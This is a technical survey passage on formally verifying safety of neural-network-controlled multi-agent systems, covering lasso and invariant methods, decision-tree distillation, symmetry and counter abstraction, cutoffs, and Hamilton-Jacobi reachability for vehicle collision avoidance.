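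The published lasso algorithm also has a flaw. It computes the set of states at each step, leaving out those that meet the goal, and reports a lasso when two of these sets overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose an agent starts anywhere in $[0,1]$, moves 0.5 to the right at each step, and has the goal of passing 10. After one step it is in $[0.5,1.5]$, which overlaps the starting set, although no run returns to an earlier position. The algorithm would wrongly conclude that the agent may never pass 10. Having the solver look for a single run whose states at two different steps are equal fixes this.

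An *inductive invariant* is an invariant that contains all the starting states. If all its states are safe, the team is safe forever. An invariant can also disprove a claim that the team eventually reaches a goal, if none of the invariant's states meets that goal.

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling for $k$ steps | can disprove | can prove |
| Lasso | can do neither | can disprove |
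| Inductive invariant | can prove | can disprove |

A proof of "eventually reach and stay" can combine unrolling with an invariance proof. Unrolling shows that every run enters some set near the landmark within $k$ steps, and the invariance proof shows that no run leaves that set.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. One search computes reachable sets step by step until a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones. The other starts from all conceivable states, safe or not, and applies the closed loop until every remaining state is safe. The system's actual runs are then safe forever, provided they were safe up to that step.

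Both searches can miss a simple invariant. For the two agents on a line, the gap halves at every step, so agent 1 never reaches agent 2. But each new set contains smaller gaps than all the earlier ones, so the first search never ends. The second search starts with states in which the agents already touch, and agents that touch stay together, so it misses the invariant too. The set of all states in which agent 1 is to the left of agent 2 would prove the property, but someone has to supply that set.

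Such a set always exists if the team is safe, because the set of all states the team can reach is one. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that a suitable barrier certificate, a function that separates safe from unsafe states, similarly exists exactly when the system is safe under every disturbance. The difficulty is in finding and checking one.

### Results for one agent and for teams

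The proofs for unlimited time concern one agent. In the Cart Pole test, a recurrent policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole's angle within each of four limits forever. Each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed every limit. With one layer of 32 units, the tool proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser ones, even though proving the tightest limit also proves them.

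To compare their method with earlier ones, they used Lunar Lander, in which one spacecraft must land in wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property was that the craft's tilt is below a limit after exactly $t$ steps, for three different limits. RNSVerify, a tool from 2019, rewrites the recurrent network as a feedforward one that grows with each step. An encoding that Hosseini and Lomuscio published in 2023 represents the memory directly. The times below are ranges over the three limits, in seconds:

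| Steps | RNSVerify | Direct encoding | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The speed-up over the direct encoding is about fourfold at ten steps, although Hosseini and colleagues describe it as about an order of magnitude at larger step counts. It is largest at the first two steps, where bound propagation alone is enough to decide the result.

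The team experiment was Simple Spread, in which two or four agents must cover as many landmarks while avoiding each other. Each agent sees the positions of all agents and landmarks and runs a policy with two recurrent layers of 8 units. Four agents thus have 64 memory values between them. Each can start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2. Hosseini and colleagues checked two bounded formulas about the first agent:

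$$\Diamond^{\le t}\Box^{\le t}(\text{near some landmark})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Box^{\le t}\Diamond^{\le t}(\text{near some landmark}),$$

for $t$ up to 9. The running time grew almost exponentially with $t$, and bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

They report that only the first formula held. This can't be right as written, because any run that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second. Such a run spends $t$ steps in a row near a landmark, and every stretch of $t$ steps that the second formula examines overlaps those steps. Swapped labels would explain the result, since the second formula is weaker and can hold when the first fails.

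The experiment shows that exact verification can handle four recurrent policies for a few steps. It doesn't prove that the agents avoid each other during those steps, because neither formula includes the distance between them.

Marzari and colleagues still list recurrent policies and multi-agent teams as open challenges. An over-approximation may contain hidden states that no real history produces, which can cause false alarms. Transformers, which handle memory by attending to a whole history, also don't fit this encoding exactly because they use functions that are not piecewise linear. Researchers have simplified other parts of the problem. Sampling can bound a recurrent policy's probability of failure, and *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) reduces questions about any number of agents to a bounded number.

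### Verifying a decision tree in place of the network

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, train a decision tree to imitate each drone's policy and verify a model built from the trees instead of the neural networks. A decision tree picks an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance.

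Their drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, exchange messages from a set of 128 codes, and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. To build the trees, Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions of the networks and described each situation by 50 features. With five drones, the trees had about 1,800 tests each and chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new situations. Trees given only the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time. The trees have no hidden state, but a few features summarise the last five steps.

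Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and analysed it with the model checker PRISM. Most of the 18 properties set a limit on a probability, for example that a collision occurs in at most 1% of episodes. "Always" and "eventually" refer to the 200 steps of an episode. With five drones, 16 of the 18 properties held, including all five safety properties, and the computed collision probability was 0.3%. The 88.9% they report is the share of properties that held, not the probability that the team is safe. Two properties failed because the team captured all three targets in only 43.8% of episodes, against a required 50%, and the drones specialised in different roles less often than required.

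The analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. It stays feasible because PRISM checks one pair of drones at a time and adds up the pairs' collision probabilities. If each pair's probability is correct, the sum is at least the probability that one or more pairs collide. But the other drones influence each pair, and Farooq and Iqbal replace those drones with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes.

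They estimate that errors in this model could add at most 1.68 percentage points to the computed total of 0.41% for seven drones. The sum is 2.09%, which exceeds the 1% threshold, although they say the result would remain well below it. They acknowledge that their bounds are not provably conservative. So even for the trees, the guarantee depends on estimated probabilities.

The step from the trees to the networks is weaker still. If a tree and its network disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance of at least one disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. Until they disagree, both produce the same run. Farooq and Iqbal therefore bound the network's failure probability by

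$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon=0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2 .$$

A probability is never above 1, so this bound carries no information. With 97.9% agreement, the tree and the network choose different actions about four times per drone in a full episode. Counting all five drones would raise the bound to about 21. Even for a single drone, the tree would have to match the network in more than 99.996% of decisions to keep the bound below 1%.

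Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% computed from the trees. The drones captured all three targets in 48.2% of episodes, 4.4 percentage points above the figure for the trees. The trees and networks disagreed mostly when a drone had at least three neighbours in radio range. Only 7% of disagreements arose when another drone was within two cells, which may explain why the collision figures are so close.

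These simulations are more direct evidence of the networks' collision rate than the verified model is. The trees are still useful because an engineer can read which tests lead to a risky action and can rerun the analysis for a different distribution of starting positions. But the 97.9% agreement was measured with drones placed uniformly at random, so for clustered starts the engineer would first need to compare the trees with the networks again.

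## How much work does symmetry among identical agents save?

Dong and colleagues needed 322 seconds to analyse one of the 45 pairs in a team of ten agents. If all ten agents have the same physics and run copies of one network, the 45 calculations are nearly the same. Symmetry can let one calculation cover many pairs, but only under conditions that a trained policy may not meet.

### When one reachable set gives another

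A *symmetry* of a closed loop is an invertible transformation $g$ of the joint state that commutes with the dynamics. Transforming the state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming:

$$F\big(g(x),\,h(w)\big)=g\big(F(x,w)\big)\qquad\text{for every state } x \text{ and every } w\in W.$$

Here $h$ is a matching transformation that maps the set of disturbances $W$ onto itself. A rotation of the team, for instance, also has to rotate the gusts. Write $R_k(X)$ for the reachable set at step $k$ from the starting set $X$. Then

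$$R_k\big(g(X)\big)=g\big(R_k(X)\big).$$

The proof is by induction. At step 0 both sides are $g(X)$. If they agree at step $k$, then

$$R_{k+1}(g(X))=\{F(g(x),h(w)) : x\in R_k(X),\,w\in W\}=\{g(F(x,w)) : x\in R_k(X),\,w\in W\}=g(R_{k+1}(X)).$$

If an over-approximation $\bar R_k$ contains $R_k(X)$, then $g(\bar R_k)$ contains $R_k(g(X))$. If $g$ also maps the unsafe set onto itself, a safety proof for $X$ applies to $g(X)$ as well.

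The two agents on the line have symmetries of both space and exchange. Shifting both agents by the same distance is a symmetry because the policy uses only the difference between their positions, and swapping them is a symmetry because they run the same policy. They moved from $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$ to $[1.5,2.5]$ and $[2,3]$ in two steps, so if both start 10 further to the right, they reach $[11.5,12.5]$ and $[12,13]$. Reflecting the line is not a symmetry, because these agents only move to the right.

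### Moving the whole team

Symmetry under shifts and rotations lets a verifier replace absolute positions with relative ones. *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations* (Maidens and Arcak, 2018) does this for a game between two vehicles, each with a position and a heading. One vehicle tries to get the other into view of its forward-facing camera, and the other tries to stay out of view. The joint state has six numbers, but the outcome depends only on the second vehicle's position and heading relative to the first, which take three numbers to describe.

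Backward reachable sets were computed over ten steps on a grid with 51 points per axis. The reduced, three-dimensional grid has 132,651 points, whereas a six-dimensional one would have about 17.6 billion. The calculation searches for each vehicle's best actions, so it doesn't involve neural policies.

Fixing one vehicle as the reference removes three numbers from the joint state, whatever the size of the team. Two vehicles then need three numbers instead of six, but ten still need 27 instead of 30. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, found the same pattern for robots on a grid. With three robots on a 6 by 6 grid, relative coordinates cut the time to check one property from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. The largest grid they could handle with three robots grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. But in their 8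 by 8 model, each additional robot still multiplies the number of possible states by 512.

Fixed obstacles and walls break these symmetries unless the transformation moves them as well. The policy can also break them. A network that receives only relative positions behaves the same everywhere, but one that receives absolute coordinates may have learned to turn slightly earlier at one end of the field than at the other. In that case, a reachable set computed at one end doesn't apply at the other.

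### Reusing reachable sets

Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, used shifts and rotations to avoid computing similar reachable sets twice. Their agents fly from waypoint to waypoint under a differential equation $\dot x=f(x,p)$, where $p$ describes the current leg of the route. The condition for a symmetry is now

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\,f(x,p)=f\big(g(x),\rho(p)\big),$$

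where $\rho$ moves the waypoints in the same way as $g$ moves the agent. If $y=g(x)$, the chain rule gives $\dot y=f(y,\rho(p))$, so the transformed path is a real path along the transformed leg.

Their tool, CacheReach, converts every leg to the same *virtual system*, whose origin is the next waypoint and one of whose axes lies along the leg. It divides the possible starting states into grid cells and looks up each cell in a store of earlier results. It computes whatever is missing, stores it, and converts the result back to ordinary coordinates. Sibai and colleagues ran it on a simple linear model with three state variables and an aircraft model with four:

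| Agents | Sets computed | Sets reused | Time with reuse | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear | 57 | 42 | 0.093 min | 0.062 min |
| 3 linear | 90 | 264 | 0.187 min | 0.52 min |
| 1 aircraft | 635 | 21 | 3.42 min | 3.71 min |
| 3 aircraft | 1,551 | 501 | 10.59 min | 15.47 min |

The paper reports time savings of up to 66%. The largest saving in these runs is 64%, for three linear agents on similar S-shaped routes. The saving was 32% for the aircraft, which flew random crossing routes that repeat less. With a single linear agent, using the store took more time than it saved.

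None of these agents had a neural network or reacted to another agent. CacheReach computes each agent's reachable sets separately and then checks whether two agents' sets overlap at the same time. The times above exclude that check.

The lack of interaction is the more serious limit for teams. The tool can shift or rotate each agent separately because the agents ignore one another. If an agent reacted to its neighbours, its reachable set would depend on their positions, and the tool would have to shift or rotate them all together. It could then reuse a stored set only when the agent and its neighbours were in a similar relative arrangement, which would probably happen less often.

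Reuse can also extend a proof to unlimited time. In one example by Sibai and colleagues, an aircraft follows an endless S-shaped route with an obstacle at the same relative position beside every leg. A few checks cover all the legs. Sibai and colleagues conclude that checking one leg is enough, but strictly, left and right turns need separate checks because the aircraft enters the next leg at a different angle. *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (Sibai and Mitra, 2020) generalizes this approach by merging symmetric legs into one, so the computed set can stop growing even if the vehicle flies away forever.

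*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) builds on that method and includes neural controllers, but it analyzes one vehicle at a time. A merged leg must avoid the obstacles near all the legs it represents, which can cause false alarms. The tool then splits the merged leg into two groups and tries again. On routes with up to hundreds of waypoints, SceneChecker was up to 20 times as fast as the reachability tools it calls. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, merging and splitting gave a 13-fold speed-up.

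SceneChecker doesn't check the symmetries that its user supplies. The user can check the condition above by algebra if the equations are known. If there is only a simulator with unknown equations, sampling can't rule out exceptions, so the resulting "proof" depends on an assumption that was tested but not proved. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) relies less on past results when designing controllers, because it uses them only to choose which control inputs to try first and still checks each one.

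### Which agents are interchangeable?

Exchanging agents is a symmetry if nothing in the closed loop depends on which agent has which number. That requires four things:

- The agents have the same physics and the same bounds on their disturbances.
- They run the same network and, if it has a memory, apply the same rule to update it.
- An agent's observation depends on the states of the others but not on their numbers or the order in which the software lists them.
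- The rule that determines an agent's neighbours depends on states, for example "everyone within 5 metres", and not on a fixed list.

Parameter sharing guarantees only that the agents' networks have the same weights. Many designs also give each network its agent's number as an input so that agents can learn different roles. The networks may then act as differently as separately trained ones.

A fixed order of neighbours has a similar effect. Suppose agent 1 lists the others by number and computes the action $a\,x_2+b\,x_3$. If agents 2 and 3 trade places, the physical situation around agent 1 is the same, but its action becomes $a\,x_3+b\,x_2$. The two actions differ unless $a=b$ or $x_2=x_3$, and ordinary training does not enforce $a=b$.

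Absolute coordinates preserve exchange symmetry, because agents that trade places also trade coordinates. They break only the symmetry under shifts and rotations. Individual goals also preserve exchange symmetry, as long as the exchange swaps the goals along with the agents.

A policy can be made independent of the order of its neighbours by summing or averaging their contributions, as graph networks do. It can also sort neighbours by distance, but then it needs a rule for ties. Software often breaks ties by agent number, and a reachable set can easily contain states in which two neighbours are equally far away, so a verifier should allow both orders at a tie.

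In the platoon of Gates and colleagues, every vehicle follows a particular other vehicle, so swapping any two changes who follows whom. Symmetry between pairs also requires symmetric starting sets. If each drone starts in its own corner of the field, the pairs face different situations even though the drones are identical.

Where all the conditions hold, the analysis by Dong and colleagues could cover all 45 pairs by checking one, which would take about five minutes on one processor instead of four hours.

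### Why an isolated pair is not enough

Even when agents are perfectly interchangeable, verifying two of them with no others present is not enough to verify the whole team, as a small example shows.

Agents on a line must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each one moves away from every agent nearer than 2 metres, by 1.5 times the shortfall. For two agents at a distance $d<2$, both move outward by $1.5(2-d)$, so the new distance is

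$$d+3(2-d)=6-2d>2.$$

If they are at least 2 metres apart, neither moves. Any two agents that start at least 1 metre apart are therefore safe forever.

With three agents at 0, 1 and 3 metres, the first two are 1 metre apart, so the middle agent moves 1.5 metres to the right, to 2.5. The agent at 3 has no other agent nearer than 2 metres, so it stays where it is. These two agents are then 0.5 metres apart, which breaks the rule, even though the proof for two agents is correct and applies to every pair.

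Symmetry lets a verifier check agents 1 and 2 instead of every pair, but the other agents must stay in the model. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* states this as a lemma for its class of interchangeable agents: a property holds for every choice of agents exactly when it holds for the first few. To save more work, a verifier needs a compact description of the other agents.

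### Counting agents instead of naming them

Suppose each of ten agents is in one of four states: waiting, moving, charging or broken. If we name the agents, there are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible assignments. If the agents are interchangeable, we need only know how many are in each state, and the number of possibilities falls to

$$\binom{10+4-1}{4-1}=\binom{13}{3}=286.$$

*Counter abstraction* tracks how many agents are in each state, rather than which agents are in which state. For a property that doesn't name particular agents, it loses nothing, because the possible next counts depend only on the current counts. The savings grow with team size. For 100 agents with four possible states each, there are 176,851 combinations of counts but about $10^{60}$ assignments of agents to states.

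Counting how many agents are in each state, instead of tracking each agent separately, helps much less when each agent has many possible states. Dividing each of a drone's 18 state variables into ten intervals gives $10^{18}$ cells per drone, so ten drones have $10^{180}$ possible assignments to cells. Exchanging the drones can merge at most $10!$ assignments (about 3.6 million) into one count, which leaves at least $10^{173}$ counts. Counting works best for large teams of very simple agents, but neural-network-controlled drones are usually complicated and work in small teams.

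An even coarser description records only which states are occupied. With four states, there are 15 possible sets of occupied states, regardless of the number of agents. If we track two named agents exactly and summarise the rest this way, $4\times4\times15=240$ combinations cover a team of any size.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, used this description for robots without neural networks. When one of the summarised robots changes state, the summary doesn't show whether others remain in the old state, so the model allows both outcomes. Because this over-approximates the real behaviour, a property proved in the model also holds for every larger team, but a failure may be a false alarm.

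Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extended counter abstraction to swarms whose robots act at random. They showed that the general problem is undecidable, so their procedure can't settle every case.

### When a few agents settle the question for all

A *cutoff* is a team size at which adding any number of agents doesn't change whether the property holds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio looked for one in the Alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm of robots within radio range of each other. A robot that loses contact turns around, and one that regains contact turns 90 degrees at random. The property was that every robot is in contact infinitely often.

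| Robots | Does every robot keep regaining contact? |
|---|---|
| 1 | No |
| 2 | Yes |
| 3 (the cutoff) | No |
| more than 3 | No |

Here too, a result proved for two agents fails for three. Suppose each robot turns around when it has lost contact with all the others. Two robots that drift apart both turn around and meet again. With three, two may head east together while the third heads west. The third loses contact, turns and follows them, but the other two are still in contact with each other and never turn. Since all three move at the same speed, the third never catches up.

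Establishing the cutoff on a 5 by 5 grid took about 9 minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. A direct check of seven robots ran out of time. The method isn't guaranteed to succeed, because some systems have no cutoff and the search for one may never end. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also say it can't handle collision avoidance, because it assumes a finite environment.

For some systems, a cutoff is known in advance. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes systems for which checking as many agents as the property mentions is enough. These agents have finitely many states, and at each step either one agent acts alone or all of them take the same action together. An agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. Drones that continually adjust to each other's positions don't fit this model.

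Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid cutoffs by searching backward from the unsafe states, using logical formulas that can describe any number of agents. In their example, robots attack a position defended by a cannon. The cannon can block one of two routes and fire at the other, and each shot always hits at least one robot. It can always stop a single robot, but two robots that take the open route together may get through. The agents again have finitely many states.

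### Neural agents in any number

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* combines the summary of occupied states with neural networks. The test case is a game in which a colony needs a guard at every step. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding uses up 2 points and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A network with two hidden layers of four ReLUs takes the agent's own health as input and outputs whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

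The analysis showed that two agents can both survive for two steps but not for three. If they take turns guarding, both are down to 2 points after two steps, and whichever guards next dies. With three agents, at least two can survive for three, four and five steps. The method's theorems extend this result to every larger colony, so adding agents can make a team safer as well as more dangerous.

This result shows only that survival is possible. The safety property, that two or three given agents survive whatever the volunteers choose, failed after one step because all the volunteers may rest at the same time. The method is sound and complete for properties with a time limit, but even with this tiny network, checking two named agents and the summary hit the one-hour timeout at three and at six steps.

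Such methods are hard to apply to drones for several reasons. A drone's position is continuous, so there are infinitely many possible sets of occupied states. In the guarding game, an agent can tell which actions the others took but not how many agents took each one, so a summary without counts loses little. But drones whose policies add up their neighbours' influence respond to how many neighbours there are. Safety also cannot hold for every number of drones in a bounded area, because beyond some number they cannot all stay the required distance apart.

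If each policy reads only its two nearest neighbours, however, there may be a more direct method than a cutoff. Two drones and their neighbours total at most six drones, whatever the size of the team. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever all pairs among these six satisfy some safety condition, the original two still satisfy it one step later. If the drones are interchangeable, the same proof applies to every pair. By induction, the condition then holds at every step for a team of any size, provided all its pairs satisfy it at the start.

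In the example on the line, this check would find the failure at once because it includes the third agent. For the drones of Chiu and colleagues, it would involve 108 state variables. The condition would have to cover more than distance, since two drones at a permitted distance may be flying toward each other. Finding a condition that every pair can maintain is the hard part, and certificates shared by all agents are one way to search for it.

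## Why does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability stop at a few vehicles?

For two vehicles, control engineers can compute the best possible safety condition using *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which finds every state from which one vehicle can still avoid the other, along with the control that avoids it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain the method as a game. One player chooses the control $a$ and tries to keep the system out of the unsafe set, while the other chooses the disturbance $b$ and tries to drive it in. The disturbance may be wind or the other vehicle's control.

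### The value of the game

Let the state follow $\dot x=f(x,a,b)$, and let $l(x)$ be positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. For two vehicles, $l$ can be the distance between them minus the smallest permitted distance. The lowest value of $l$ during a run then measures the run's closest call. The *value function* gives the closest call when both players do their best:

$$V(x,t)=\max_{a(\cdot)}\;\min_{b(\cdot)}\;\min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l\big(x(\tau)\big).$$

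The analysis gives the disturbance a slight advantage by letting it depend on the current control, but not on future control. A guarantee proved under this assumption also holds against ordinary wind.

If $V(x,0)>0$, the controller can keep the system safe up to the horizon $T$. The states with $V(x,0)\le0$, from which the disturbance can force a violation, form the *backward reachable tube*. The value function solves a partial differential equation:

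$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_a\min_b\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,a,b),\;\; l(x)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x).$$

When both players play optimally, the value stays constant along a run until the closest approach, so the first term is zero until then. The second term keeps $V$ from exceeding $l$, because the smallest separation over the rest of the run can't be larger than the current separation. A solver starts from $V=l$ at the horizon and works backward in time.

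A braking vehicle shows the equation at work. Let $z$ be the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and $s$ the closing speed, with

$$\dot z=-s,\qquad \dot s=-a+b,\qquad |a|\le3,\quad |b|\le1.$$

The gap must stay above 1 metre. With full braking and the worst disturbance, the closing speed falls by 2 metres per second every second, so the gap shrinks by another $s^2/4$ metres. If the horizon is long enough for this, $V=z-1-s^2/4$ for $s>0$. This $V$ doesn't change with time, and it satisfies the equation:

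$$\max_a\min_b\Big[-s-\tfrac s2(-a+b)\Big]=-s+\tfrac{3s}2-\tfrac s2=0.$$

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the boundary of the tube is at a gap of 26 metres. The vehicle can always avoid a violation if the gap is larger, but no controller can guarantee this at 26 metres or less.

Forward reachability with boxes or zonotopes requires a controller in advance and adds error at every step. The Hamilton-Jacobi solution supplies the best control, which is the $a$ that attains the maximum. The vehicle needs this control only at the tube's boundary and can use any control elsewhere. The tube can also have any shape, so the analysis doesn't report a false collision when a route could pass an obstacle on either side.

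In practice, a solver stores $V$ at grid points and estimates its derivatives from neighbouring points. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that even accurate schemes make errors because $V$ isn't differentiable everywhere. Numerical error can therefore put the computed boundary on the wrong side of the true one.

### What the grid costs

In relative coordinates, two planar vehicles, each with a position and a heading, need three dimensions, and each further vehicle adds three. With 100 grid points per dimension and four bytes per value, one time step requires:

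| Vehicles | Dimensions | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | $10^6$ | 4 megabytes |
| 3 | 6 | $10^{12}$ | 4 terabytes |
| 4 | 9 | $10^{18}$ | 4 million terabytes |

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) solved a three-dimensional problem of the size in the first row, with a 20-second horizon, in at most two seconds on one graphics processor. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of points, three vehicles would take about 23 days and four about 63,000 years.

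A coarser grid is of limited help because it loses resolution. With 20 points per dimension, three vehicles need only 64 million points, but on a field 200 metres wide the points are more than 10 metres apart. *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems* (Chen, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) puts the limit at about five dimensions and a pair of vehicles.

Some larger systems can be split into smaller subsystems. The tutorial by Bansal and colleagues includes reachable tubes for quadrotors with six and ten state variables, whose equations separate this way. The obvious way to split a team is into pairs of vehicles.

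### Why pairs do not simply add up

A vehicle may be able to avoid each of two others but not both at once. Suppose three vehicles on a line can all move at up to 1 metre per second, and the middle one must stay at least 1 metre from its neighbours, whatever they do. Neither neighbour can close in alone, because the middle vehicle can retreat just as fast. The tube for a pair therefore contains only states in which the two vehicles are already less than 1 metre apart. But if the three start at 0, 5 and 10 metres and the outer two approach at full speed, the outer two are 2 metres apart after four seconds, and the middle vehicle can't keep its distance from both after that.

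A remedy exists for exactly three vehicles. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (Shih and El Ghaoui, 2021) describes and generalises a scheme that uses integer programming to assign which vehicle avoids which. A pair's value function is computed for the other vehicle's worst-case behaviour, so only one vehicle in each pair needs to avoid the other. When several pairs come close to their boundaries, vehicle 1 avoids 2, vehicle 2 avoids 3, and vehicle 3 avoids 1, which covers every pair while each vehicle avoids only one other.

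Four vehicles form six pairs, so four duties can't cover them all. $N$ vehicles form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is more than $N$ when $N > 3$. The scheme still runs with more than three vehicles, and the tutorial shows a simulation with eight, but the proof covers only three. According to Shih and El Ghaoui, a later method guarantees safety for four vehicles if some of them can leave the airspace when there is no other way to resolve the conflict.

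Shih and El Ghaoui extend the three-vehicle scheme to any number of vehicles by grouping them into three clusters and treating each cluster as one large vehicle. All vehicles in a cluster start with the same heading and apply the same control at every moment, so the distances between them never change. In a simulation, 15 vehicles visited 16 targets without a collision, and each time step took 0.018 seconds to compute on a laptop.

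However, a cluster flies as a rigid formation and visits every target that any member needs. One vehicle with a single target belonged to a cluster that had to visit six. The proof also assumes no disturbance. In the simulation, some vehicles in a cluster started barely more than the minimum distance apart, so a gust that pushed one slightly towards another would have brought them too close.

### Giving vehicles an order of priority

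Chen, Fisac and colleagues avoid the joint problem by ranking the vehicles. The first vehicle plans its route as if it were alone. The second treats the first as a moving obstacle, the third treats the first two the same way, and so on. Each plan involves only one vehicle's state, so the computation grows linearly with the number of vehicles. In their four-vehicle example, fixed destinations and obstacles rule out relative coordinates, so the joint problem has 12 dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, a joint grid would have $10^{24}$ points, while four separate grids have 4 million in total.

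The ranking works like a one-way chain of contracts, since each vehicle relies only on those above it to stay in the space they have reserved. But the vehicles at the bottom bear all the delays. The original method also assumes that every vehicle knows the routes planned before its own and that all vehicles follow their routes exactly.

Wind prevents vehicles from following exact routes, so Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information*, reserve a region that contains every position a vehicle could occupy. The region's size depends on the information available to the other vehicles, which may be the vehicle's exact control law, only the fact that it will arrive on time, or a route and how far the vehicle can stray from it.

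Chen, Bansal and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder*, tested all three with four vehicles that had to arrive at the same moment. The table lists how long before that moment each vehicle had to leave, in the simulation's units of time:

| What the others know | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Vehicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact control law | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
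| Only that it arrives on time | 1.35 | 1.97 | 2.66 | 3.39 |
| A route and the largest deviation | 1.61 | 3.16 | 3.57 | 2.47 |

Vehicle 1 leaves at the same time in the first two cases because it ignores the others. Vehicle 4 has to leave much earlier when it knows less about the vehicles above it. In the third case, even vehicle 1 leaves earlier, because every vehicle plans a slower route and keeps some speed and turning ability in reserve against the wind.

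With disturbances alone, computation still grows linearly with the number of vehicles. It grows quadratically when the plan must also allow for an intruder, a vehicle outside the scheme that may try to cause a collision. Chen, Bansal and colleagues assume one intruder at a time, with known dynamics, that stays for a limited period. The safety margins are so large that, in their example, the lowest-ranked vehicle had almost reached its target before the highest-ranked one took off.

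After the intruder leaves, the vehicles that avoided it need new routes, and in the worst case every vehicle does. Bansal, Chen and Tomlin (2017), in *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder*, limit how many vehicles need new routes by keeping them further apart. They simulated 50 vehicles over San Francisco, a joint state of 150 numbers, with an intruder that stays for at most 10 seconds. The intruder needs at least 3.3 seconds to get from one vehicle to the next, so it can disrupt at most three.

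Planning took about 9 seconds per vehicle on two graphics processors, or 15 minutes per vehicle with a slower implementation on an ordinary desktop processor. Replanning for three vehicles would therefore take about 27 seconds, during which a vehicle at its top speed travels 675 metres. Bansal, Chen and Tomlin expect more hardware to cut the planning time to a fraction of a second. The wide spacing is harder to remove because it results from worst-case assumptions about the wind, the intruder and the vehicles.

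### Storing the value function in a network

A neural network can store the value function without a grid. This network is a tool for the analysis and is separate from the policies that steer the agents. *DeepReach* (2020) introduced the approach. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the form of the learned function as

$$V_\theta(x,t)=l(x)+(T-t)\,\Pi_\theta(x,t),$$

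where $\Pi_\theta$ is the network. At $t=T$ the second term vanishes, so the condition at the horizon holds whatever the weights. Training samples states at random and reduces the *residual*, the amount by which the differential equation fails to hold. It begins near the horizon and slowly moves backward in time.

The network can represent the joint problem directly. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) contrasts this with earlier methods, which merged the reachable tubes of separate pairs of vehicles and so could miss a squeeze like the one on the line.

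*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that DeepReach has worked on systems with up to ten dimensions, enough for three planar vehicles. It attributes the difficulty of going further to a very weak training signal over most of the state space and to errors near the horizon that spread to earlier times. The paper addresses both problems with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the future and so provides approximate values to train on. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) also train on such values in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*.

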